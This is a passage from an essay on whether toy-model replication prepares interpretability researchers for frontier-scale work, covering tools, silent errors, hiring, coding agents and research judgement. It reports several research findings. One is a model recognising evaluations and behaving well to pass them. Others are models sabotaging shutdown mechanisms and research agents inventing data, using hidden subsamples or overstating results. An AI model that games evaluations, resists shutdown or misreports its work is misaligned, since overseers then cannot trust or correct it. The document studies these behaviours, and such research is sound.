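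The newer release also includes dictionaries that span several layers, like those behind attribution graphs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that these are harder to train because a feature that starts in one layer may contribute to many others, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The team divided the weights among many devices and used code that skips inactive features, which kept the growth in computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. It also started training from finished single-layer dictionaries. Even so, it trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest models and used four selected layers for the others.

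A learner can now download trained sparse autoencoders instead of training them. In his 2025 guide, Nanda advises beginners to learn to use one without worrying about how to train it, and to avoid projects that need a lot of compute. This is sensible advice for getting started, but beginners who follow it don't practice the engineering that such work requires.

### One model on several GPUs

Engineers have to divide a model that doesn't fit on one GPU. Tensor parallelism splits each large weight matrix among several GPUs, which compute their shares at the same time and add up the results. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. In models such as DeepSeek-V3, expert parallelism also puts the alternative MLPs, called experts, on different GPUs.

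*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that older methods for reading and steering activations assume a single device, and presents a version that works at normal speed on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its claim that such work was effectively impossible on large models is too strong. Google DeepMind researchers had patched activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in 2023, although they had the company's own infrastructure.

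*vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 tool published through the UK government's code repository, adds probes and steering to vLLM, a fast program for running language models. When tensor parallelism splits a model across GPUs, every GPU holds the same residual stream after the GPUs add up their results, so the tool can save an activation from just one of them. But it has to add a steering vector on every GPU, because otherwise later layers would combine steered and unsteered values.

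vLLM also processes tokens from many requests together, to avoid wasting the hardware. The tool must therefore keep a record of which tokens belong to which request, or a vector meant for one prompt would change the answer to another. In a toy notebook, one row of the array is usually one prompt, and this problem doesn't arise.

The effort makes experiments faster. The developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, an older open model, and saved one layer's activations. Their tool was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face software and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, the library on which many beginners learn. At that ratio, an experiment that takes ten minutes with their tool would take about seven and a half hours with TransformerLens. The developers had tuned their tool on the same cluster, which may have given it an advantage.

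They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. The run took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs. They built for this size partly because a 2026 study by Read and colleagues had found that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated, and had not found this in smaller models. A researcher limited to one GPU could not have studied this behavior.

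### Which tools, and which habits carry over

TransformerLens names each important point inside a model. A user can save the activations at that point or attach a hook, a small function that changes them during a run. Earlier versions rewrote every supported architecture in a common form, so support for new models lagged. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a design that keeps each model's original code and adds an adapter. The April release supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Its new loading method could not yet spread a model over several devices, but Larson hoped to add this within three months.

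With nnsight, another library, researchers can run an experiment on their own machine or on a remote service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library records the requested interventions as a graph, which the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) then executes remotely. NDIF gives researchers a free access key, and its models include Llama-3.1-405B. That model's weights take 810 GB at 16 bits, so hosting it privately would require at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. NDIF users share the hardware and the loaded model.

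Companies also build their own tools. Anthropic's is called Garcon, and its staff use it to reach a language model's internals from a notebook.

| Tool | Version or date | Model size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 3.0, April 2026 | Nanda's 2025 advice was to use it up to 9 billion parameters | No loading across devices through the new method at release |
| nnsight with NDIF | 0.6.3 in the speed tests for vLLM-Lens | Up to 405 billion parameters on NDIF | Remote users depend on what the service can run |
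| vLLM-Lens | 2026 | Tested up to 1 trillion parameters | Reads and changes only the residual stream |
| Garcon | In-house | Anthropic's language models | Outsiders can't use it |

The basic way of working carries over well. According to its migration guide, TransformerLens keeps the commands for saving activations and running a model with hooks, so most old notebooks need few changes. Researchers who move to nnsight have to learn new syntax for the same operations. Those who use Garcon also work in a notebook. So a person who has practised patching on GPT-2 Small can be useful inside a large company before understanding its infrastructure, if an engineer has already connected the notebook to the model.

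The freedom to change any weight, head or neuron in a toy model carries over less well to larger models. vLLM-Lens supports probes and steering vectors, but as released it can't patch an individual attention head. A researcher who moves to a larger model may have to choose a different experiment because the original one is too slow or the tool doesn't support it.

### Errors that produce no error message

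Code for large models often fails visibly, for example when a GPU runs out of memory. Errors are more dangerous when the program still finishes and produces a believable plot.

Chat formatting is a common source of error. Chat models are trained on text in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, and the markers differ between model families. GPT-2 Small has no such format, so a learner who has worked only with that model may pass in a question without the markers. The chat model will probably still answer, and its behaviour may be only slightly worse, but its activations come from a kind of input that was rare in its chat training. Nanda warns that this can corrupt results without anyone noticing, and recommends comparing the model's scores with the official ones.

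The markers in a formatted conversation can also cause a probe to read a different token from the one the researcher means to study. A probe on the last token of each prompt might read a question mark in plain text, but with the markers added it often reads one that opens the model's reply. The code runs in both cases, but the probe measures different things.

Software updates can cause similar errors. Just before its output step, a transformer multiplies each dimension of the residual stream by a learned factor. The older TransformerLens loader merged these factors into the output weights by default. The new one keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. This change affects calculations of how much each component adds to a token's logit.

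For example, suppose component A writes (2, 0) to a two-dimensional residual stream and component B writes (0, 1). The learned factors are 0.5 and 3, and both output weights are 1. Ignoring the other rescaling, A contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and B contributes 1 × 3 = 3. If code written for output weights that already include the factors is run on the unprocessed model, it gives 2 for A and 1 for B. This ranks the components in the wrong order, and the code raises no error.

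A good test of a tool compares its output with that of a trusted version of the same model. TransformerLens now has tests that do this for its adapters. People replicating toy-model results can check theirs against the published ones, but researchers running a new experiment on a large model have to find their own reference.

### What employers ask for

In an earlier version of its advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic sought someone to run experiments "both quickly in toy scenarios and at scale in large models", and it used nearly the same words in *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. Experimenting on toy models was therefore part of the job at a company with frontier-scale models, and not only a way for outsiders to learn.

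The later version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* leaves out the toy scenarios. Its main subjects are training across thousands of chips, a custom system for editing activations while a model runs, and safety audits with deadlines. The change may only mean that Anthropic now divides the work differently between engineers and scientists. Both versions call for at least five to ten years of experience building software. The earlier one also called for some research experience, which the later one does not require.

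The scientist role puts more weight on research, including some earlier work on interpretability. But Anthropic expects everyone on the team to write code, and its only firm technical requirement for scientists is familiarity with Python. A strong set of replications might help someone show they can write and run experiments, but it can't substitute for years of maintaining large systems.

Nanda has written that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Google DeepMind's interpretability team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. He distinguishes fluency in a notebook from a deeper ability to navigate a large codebase, design complex software and write code that others can maintain. The deeper ability matters more inside a big company than for an independent researcher. His only suggestions for learning it are to work on larger codebases and to program with more experienced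 people.

These statements describe hiring needs and don't measure who does good research. They are still fairly strong evidence of what toy replications leave out, because both companies work on large models every day and have no obvious reason to exaggerate their need for engineers.

### Open models and coding agents

The reasons not to worry about this gap have become much stronger since 2024. A learner can download dictionaries for a 27-billion-parameter model, run experiments on a hosted 405-billion-parameter model, and ask a coding agent (a language model that can edit files, run programs and respond to the results) to write the code. Few outside researchers need to shuffle a petabyte of data themselves.

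Coding agents also help to build the tools. Larson was developing a Claude-based agent to write first drafts of adapters for new architectures. The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's poorly documented internals, where the difficult record-keeping happens. This fits Nanda's guess that shallow engineering skills will be easier to automate than deep ones.

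Agents have also improved quickly at replicating papers. *PaperBench* (2025) tests agents on reproducing 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades their work on 8,316 points. The best agent initially scored 21.0% and used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Kimi K2.5 at 63.5%, though the two scores may come from different setups.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents had the original data and code, and the researchers had already confirmed that every result could be reproduced. The researchers concluded that agents were becoming reliable at carrying out established procedures, but didn't test whether agents could choose the right method.

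In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), agents worked on four papers in twelve runs. They had to keep records in a workspace and pass validation checks before counting a result as finished. The paper argues that prompt instructions alone cannot hold an agent to a standard throughout a long task. A human beginner can use the same safeguards by writing down in advance what would count as a successful replication.

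### Agents on interpretability tasks

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on published circuits, including the one for the John-and-Mary task, in models no larger than LLaMA-7B. They gave the agent a list of the components in each circuit and asked it to explain what each one does. The agent could patch activations, examine attention and write new prompts, and it used these tools an average of 14.2 times per component. Its explanations came fairly close to those of human experts.

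Yet an ordinary language model did about as well when given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one step, so planning experiments didn't give the agent a consistent advantage, at least on this measure. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the published results and that it could guess others from superficial clues, so an agent that reproduces a famous circuit may be recalling it from the paper.

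Sometimes the human answer was doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the published label would have penalised it for finding this.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined the code as well as the conclusions of 30 interpretability projects: ten replications by an agent, ten open-ended projects by an agent and ten code repositories written by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, though the standard was strict, since failing one check in any of three automated evaluations counted as a problem. People's code failed too. One repository lacked the code for its probes, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

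Typical faults included missing packages, models that failed to load and arrays of the wrong shape. Agents often fixed the shape errors by inspecting the arrays, much as a learner does. They were less reliable when the code ran but gave a bad answer. In a replication of the John-and-Mary circuit, the isolated circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect it may have remembered the published conclusion.

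In another replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. A second run gave 0.72. The results differed because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned this in its report. None of the human reviewers noticed, but the automated evaluator did because it reran the experiment on all the data.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes similar problems in the company's daily use of agents for interpretability. Its agents could set up experiments quickly, and one rediscovered a feature for a type of RNA in a model trained on DNA. But they also invented data when a bug blocked them, stressed the one positive result among many negative ones, and accepted 100% accuracy that came from a mistake. Goodfire found that people's time for checking results had become the main limit on how many experiments it could use.

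These studies used models from 2025 or early 2026, so current agents probably make such mistakes less often, but the kinds of mistake are still useful to know about. Someone who has calculated a logit difference by hand should see at once that −4.2% is a failure, while someone who has only asked agents for finished replications might read the conclusion without noticing the problem.

Coding agents make toy replication less valuable as programming practice, but they give learners another reason to understand each step. They also make the practice easy to skip, since they are especially likely to have memorised published toy results. Nanda advises beginners to write the code for course exercises themselves and use a language model only as a tutor. For later research, he recommends using agents for much of the coding, but suggests rewriting the most important experiments by hand before publishing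 if an agent wrote most of the original code.

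## Research judgement: choosing questions, doubting results and knowing when to stop

When a coding agent can write and run an experiment in minutes, researchers spend more of their time deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. These skills are slow to learn. Nanda ranks research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them, and advises beginners to start with the skills that have the fastest feedback. The last column of the table below applies this ranking to the superposition and modular-addition replications.

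| Time to feedback | Skills | Practice in a toy replication |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; reading a single result | A lot |
| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Plenty on concepts, little on exploring |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; spotting a bad idea before spending a project on it | Very little, because the paper has made these decisions |
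| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | None |

Someone who works full-time for twelve weeks has about 480 hours. At one plot an hour, they can misread hundreds of plots and correct their mistakes. If each project lasts two weeks, they decide only six times whether to continue it. In those twelve weeks, they may not find out whether a question they chose themselves was any good.

Nanda doesn't treat this as a reason to avoid replication. A beginner without good questions can borrow one from a paper or a mentor and practise the faster skills on it. But someone who completes five replications hasn't chosen any of the questions, so their record provides little evidence about the bottom half of the table.

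### Blind tests on toy models

Learners can use the known answers in toy models to check their code. They can also use them to find out that a convincing explanation is false, especially if someone else keeps the answer secret.

In 2023 the MIT researcher Stephen Casper posed two mechanistic interpretability challenges. In each, participants had to explain a small trained network and recover the secret rule Casper had used to label its training data. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that researchers usually pick models and tasks on which their methods are likely to succeed. Participants in his challenges could not choose the model or the task. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe how they solved both challenges, starting at a hackathon, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

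The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its rule compared each image with one fixed image by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images very close to the fixed one or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0. The network had learned detectors for the fixed image and "anti-detectors" for images unlike it. The solvers checked this with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent and tests whether the network still performs well. Casper had released the fixed image as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network.

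The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers (x, y) into two classes. Its rule added and subtracted points under several conditions. One step raised x to the power 1.5, dropped the fractional part and took the remainder after division by 8. With y = 50, the remainders for x = 11, 12 and 13 are 4, 1 and 6, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The rule also contained the number 113, so someone who had just finished the modular-addition project might well have started looking for waves.

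The network had no such algorithm. Nearly all of its computation happened in its embeddings, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that it had never learned the rule, so nobody could recover the rule from its weights. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He thought the network labelled each point by interpolating from its neighbours, and that researchers should stop expecting neat programs like the one in the modular-addition paper. Casper also cites some theoretical work in support, but the two challenges don't support such a general conclusion, because the first network did have a neat mechanism.

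The second result is a useful surprise for a learner because this network got most answers right without having learned the rule behind them, whereas the modular-addition network carries out its task exactly. A blind challenge also exposes people to dead ends, which published accounts tend to omit. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn say they wrote up their solutions with hindsight and left out the wrong turns. Several other people who attempted the challenges told Casper they were stuck.

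Casper still called both challenges completely toy and wanted later ones to use realistic networks. A reader answered that toy problems are accessible, take few resources to repeat and isolate one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can discard any solution that fails to scale. Casper replied that toy problems and hand-picked tasks had helped make the field relatively unproductive. His complaint is about the methods the field produces, but a small problem that isolates one difficulty may be a good exercise even if it never leads to a useful method.

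Learners can practise on Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which offers a small trained network each month, except during a summer break, and leaves them to find the algorithm. One of the networks predicts how many distinct symbols appear in a sequence of ten. Learners have to come up with hypotheses and abandon most of them, which a replication rarely requires. However, someone else still chooses the question, and learners know in advance that there is an algorithm to find.

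### When an explanation is finished

A learner replicating a result can stop when their plot matches the published one, but without a published plot it is hard to say when an explanation is complete, even for a tiny network.

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

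These two networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a sequence of only two numbers, ARC could write down a perfect version by hand. It keeps two values, u and v, which start at zero, and updates both each time it reads a number x:

u′ = ReLU(v − u + x)

v′ = ReLU(u − v − x)

At the end, it picks the first position if u is larger and the second if v is larger. Given 3 and then 5, u = 3 and v = 0 after the first number, and u = 2 and v = 0 after the second, so it picks the first position. This is correct because 3 is the smaller number. The trained version has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences because some of its weights don't quite balance. ARC calculated this rate from the weights.

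The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and gets 95.3% of sequences right. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of them, for example, tracks the largest number before the latest one. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99%, but that network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to them. An algorithm that can solve the task isn't necessarily the one the trained network uses, so a learner could easily stop too early, with several neurons explained and an algorithm that works.

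ARC's standard is that an explanation should predict the network's accuracy at least as precisely as running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. With N random inputs and a true accuracy of p, the typical error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.953 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points. An explanation has to estimate p as accurately by reasoning from the weights, and nobody at ARC knows how to do that for the 432-parameter network. Hardly anyone could apply this standard to a language model, but someone who has tried to meet it on a small network should at least be slower to claim that a few easily interpreted neurons explain the rest of a model.

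### The pragmatic case against toys

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped aiming for near-complete explanations. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, find a proxy task they can attempt on current models, and try the simplest methods first. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that the goal was closer. However, researchers may optimise for the task and lose sight of the goal. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test and miss real deception.

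The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it spent months trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of that year. The error went down, but the team couldn't say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be. In a toy model of superposition this hardly matters, because the researcher can compare the dictionary with the true features.

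The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a named person. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler tools usually worked better.

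Google DeepMind makes two claims that seem to conflict. It says that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to other safety problems. But its list of "robustly useful settings", where it expects open-ended exploration to be productive, excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small. It considers these models so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

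The claims are compatible because the first is about researchers' skills, which can carry over to a new model even when findings don't, and the second is about where to look for new findings. The team still accepts that there can be great projects on small models, and asks only for a more convincing reason to do them. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, similarly advises the field to analyse problems that matter and not only toy problems chosen to show off a method.

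However, the first claim gives toy replication less support than it seems to. The team lists five strengths of interpretability researchers:

- working with a model's internals;
- explaining in depth why a behaviour occurs;
- testing hypotheses about complex behaviour when nobody knows the truth;
- picking out the main factors behind a particular response;
- discovering things they weren't looking for.

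A toy replication clearly trains the first. It trains hypothesis testing, but in a setting where somebody knows the truth, and it barely trains the last. The team also suspects that people who like empirical science are more likely to be drawn to interpretability. If so, some of them may already have had these strengths.

Toy models are also no longer the only models with known answers. Researchers can fine-tune a large model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The test is imperfect. In one such exercise, the investigators had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do much of the investigation by searching the data well. But the test lets people check their conclusions against the truth on a model that holds conversations and follows instructions.

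### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The first of the team's two main examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, which found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, so the result showed little about how it would behave outside them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. As Nanda describes it, the method compares the model's activations on a prompt that says it is in a test with those on a prompt that says it is talking to a real user:

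v = h(test) − h(real user)

The researchers then subtracted the vector v from the model's activations during the evaluation, changing each activation h to h − αv, where α sets the strength. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. One pair of prompts was enough to make the vector, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The 8% needs some care because the vector might contain more than awareness of being tested. If it also carried something related to bad behaviour, the steering itself could have caused part of the rise. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours in question. The model may still have noticed the tests without mentioning them.

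Choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would ruin the measurement. Suppose a researcher runs 100 tests with each of 20 vectors, and none of the vectors changes the true misbehaviour rate of 3%. The highest of the 20 measured rates will still be 6% or more about four times out of five. The researcher should therefore pick the vector by how well it suppresses the model's awareness of the test, and only then look at the behaviour.

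A person trained mainly on the superposition model would probably have begun by searching an autoencoder's dictionary for an "I am being tested" feature. That would have been reasonable, since the Google DeepMind team says it would have expected autoencoders to help here too. Someone who had just finished the modular-addition project might have spent months trying to trace how the model recognises a test. Practice with activation patching leads more directly to what worked, because every patching experiment starts with a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. These are guesses, because nobody has compared how people with different training approach the problem.

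### Models that resist being shut down

In the second example, the researchers never looked at activations. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which sounds like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each one, and submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it learned that running it again would shut the machine down. Obeying therefore meant leaving the maths unfinished. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

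| What the user told the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The researchers got the idea for the third version from reading the model's chain of thought. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. This suggested that it didn't know which of two instructions took priority, so the researchers told it which one did. They also tried the last three versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both complied every time.

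Looking at a file before obeying counted as a failure, so 7% compliance doesn't mean that the other 93% of runs were attempts to sabotage the shutdown. No failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The third version changed two things at once. It set the priority, and it told the model to keep running the command, because in some failed runs the model had interpreted obeying as doing nothing. Anyone who has designed pairs of prompts for patching should spot this. The last version, which removes the conflict altogether, is better evidence that the conflict was the cause.

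A good prompt removed shutdown resistance in three models in one environment, but this doesn't show that any clear instruction would do the same elsewhere. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some of the models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, and the wording and position of the instruction made a big difference. Google DeepMind had already found that Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than its own.

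People can also accept the same data and still disagree about how alarming the result is. One reader argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task shows exactly the reasoning people worry about, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. A member of the team replied that this differs from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a drive.

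A toy replication would give a researcher little reason to start by reading the model's reasoning, because a modular-addition network writes no reasoning and has no instructions to misunderstand. A researcher who associated rigour with activations might have asked for access to Gemini's weights, which outsiders can't get and which even the team found expensive to work with. The design of the experiment is closer to toy-model work. The researchers formed a hypothesis, changed the factor they thought mattered, predicted the result and added a control, much as Nanda and colleagues did when they deleted frequencies. The team says that planning a careful patching experiment isn't very different from choosing the right small edit to a prompt.

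Beginners can replicate this kind of work too. In BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a project from a one-week course sprint in December 2025, a learner set out to rebuild the Palisade experiment from end to end. The replication needs no access to weights, and the learner has two competing published interpretations to weigh, whereas a toy replication usually comes with one that everybody accepts.

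### Curiosity and the two-week limit

For exploratory work, which can't always start with a proxy task, Google DeepMind recommends setting a time limit in advance. Its own target is two weeks. It advises researchers to step back every few days and ask what the main idea is. When the time runs out, they should look for an objective test of what they found, and if they can't find one, drop the project or extend it once.

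Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin followed roughly this pattern in a project that the team supervised. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. At each token of the reasoning model's output, they compared its predictions with those of the base model it came from, using

D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)).

Here p(t) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to token t, q(t) is the base model's, and D is zero when they agree. D was small almost everywhere, with a few large values at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model outputs "Wait" and backtracks. When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it corrected its course quite well. They concluded that the base model could already backtrack but could not identify when to do so. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning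 model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Replicating a result gives no practice at finding a question in the data and then devising a test for it, as the researchers did here.

Lindsey works with looser limits. The five-person team at Anthropic takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries probes, features and steering until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The team began steering Sonnet 4.5 when they wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, Christina Lu and colleagues spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and eventually found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent it. Until then they could not ask anything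 testable, such as whether holding the model at the assistant end of that direction makes it harder to manipulate.

Google DeepMind's team admires this work but doesn't recommend it to most people. It points out that Lindsey's team has excellent research taste and gets to examine new frontier models before almost anyone else, which makes interesting discoveries easier to find. Someone who has only replicated toy results has neither advantage, so a strict time limit is probably better for them, even if it sometimes makes them give up too early.

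Other critics think the pragmatic approach would make the field miss its most important discoveries. Richard Ngo, in a comment on the pragmatic vision, wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the same argument about Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky when there was no practical reason to. A reader objected that Galileo had struggled for years with the great questions of astronomy and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction matters for training because it means that useful curiosity depends on knowing which questions are open and important. A learner can find that out from the literature, but not from a single paper whose question is already closed.

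*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) is the reply most favourable to small models. Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that complete explanations are still worth pursuing and that researchers get good feedback because they can measure whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In 2022, a circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads. Gao and colleagues have since trained sparser models in which about half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain behaviours of similar complexity. Their method can't scale to frontier models, but Gao expects a fully understood small model to teach researchers how to understand the next larger one. A commenter doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and added that self-repair makes even partial guarantees hard to get.

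Practice on toy models is close to the real work if Gao is right, at least for people who join that programme, but if the pragmatists are right, it is preparation for a different kind of work. A newcomer can't settle this disagreement, but both sides insist on a test that could prove the researcher wrong.

### Whether AI can supply the judgement

A learner's lack of judgement would matter less if AI systems could choose the questions and check the answers. So far, they are much better at solving problems that people have already defined. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each failure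 came with a way to measure it, so the agents had a proxy task from the start.

Choosing between research ideas has proved harder for AI models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and only judgements they reported strong confidence in were kept. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the resulting 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%. Random guessing would score at least that high about once in 25 attempts, so the model probably has some ability here, though clearly less than the researchers.

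The test may underrate both the researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 apparently used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The labels also record what experienced people preferred, which may differ from what would have worked. Someone would have to carry out both proposals in a pair and wait months for the results to find out which worked better.

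## What researchers and training programmes report

No published trial seems to have followed people from toy-model training into work on frontier-scale models. The available evidence is interviews with researchers, advice from employers, and training programmes' reports on their own participants, and almost all of it comes from people who succeeded.

### Neel Nanda's career

Nanda's career is the best documented, and it doesn't follow the path from replicating toy results as a beginner to studying larger models. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (The Inside View), he recalls finishing a maths degree at Cambridge in 2020 and nearly taking a job in finance. Instead he spent a year on three internships, in theory, in fairness and robustness, and in interpretability, none of which really suited him. He then joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah, a founder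 of the field. By the time of his 2023 interview on another podcast, AXRP, he had left to do independent research.

Nanda's first toy-model work was original research under an expert mentor. At Anthropic he helped write the 2021 framework paper and named three ways one attention head can use another's output. The team found induction heads in a two-layer model, and for its next paper it looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found them in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla too.

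He did the modular-addition project after leaving Anthropic, and he credits it mainly with giving him confidence. He had been able to tell himself that his earlier results were really other people's, but he led this project himself, and it convinced him that he wanted to stay in the field. A replication is less likely to have that effect, because the learner knows somebody else found the result first.

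Nanda also did well by extending other people's work. One group had trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that linear probes, the simplest kind, couldn't read the state of the board from its activations. Nanda found this odd, because models usually represent things as directions, which a linear probe should detect. The probes worked once he used them to detect whether a square held the current player's colour, rather than whether it was black or white. The model has to play both sides, so describing squares relative to the current player is more useful to it. A general idea about how networks represent things carried over to a new model, even though a human player's way of describing the board was misleading.

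In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda says that the modular-addition result in particular, along with Olah's work on image models, inspired his early belief that researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He still thinks it was worth finding out how far this could go, but has concluded that the ambitious version of this goal hasn't worked out. This is one person's recollection, but it is direct evidence for the critics' claim that a clean toy result can raise expectations too high.

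Nanda now describes himself as a convert to probes, which he calls simple and boring. In one test, a probe recognised harmful requests 99.9% of the time, even when users had disguised them well enough to get the model to help. He warned the interviewer not to be too impressed, since few people had yet had a chance to try to fool such probes. Probes explain very little about how the model works, so someone who judged them by the standard of the modular-addition paper might never have tried them.

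### How Nanda's advice changed

In 2022 Nanda recommended the superposition paper as a good source of first projects, because its models are tiny and train quickly, and its results are easy to replicate. Even then, he told readers to study the main intuitions closely and skim most of the rest. He thought the geometry was fascinating but didn't obviously generalise to real models.

He gave a stronger warning in the 2023 interview. He described people who come to AI safety through theoretical arguments, form elegant hypotheses on toy models, and write detailed research proposals that include no step for checking whether real language models behave the same way. He called this a crucial mistake. But he was criticising people who study only toy models, and in the same interview he called induction heads one of the best vindications of toy-model research.

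By September 2025 he had listed research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads, citing his own grokking work as the example. He argued that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific insights will generalise because the models are so artificial. His list also includes finding circuits by patching a model's components and making small improvements to sparse autoencoders.

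This was a judgement about what to research, and it doesn't directly answer whether toy replication is good practice. Nanda deliberately put the list after his advice on beginners' first projects, because he thinks they shouldn't worry about novelty while they are learning. His suggestions for those first projects are more revealing:

| Starter project | What the learner works with | Skills practised |
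|---|---|---|
| Extend the finding that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request | A chat model | Activation patching, steering |
| Apply the resampling methods from *Thought Anchors* to new kinds of prompts | A reasoning model | Working with a modern model through its programming interface |
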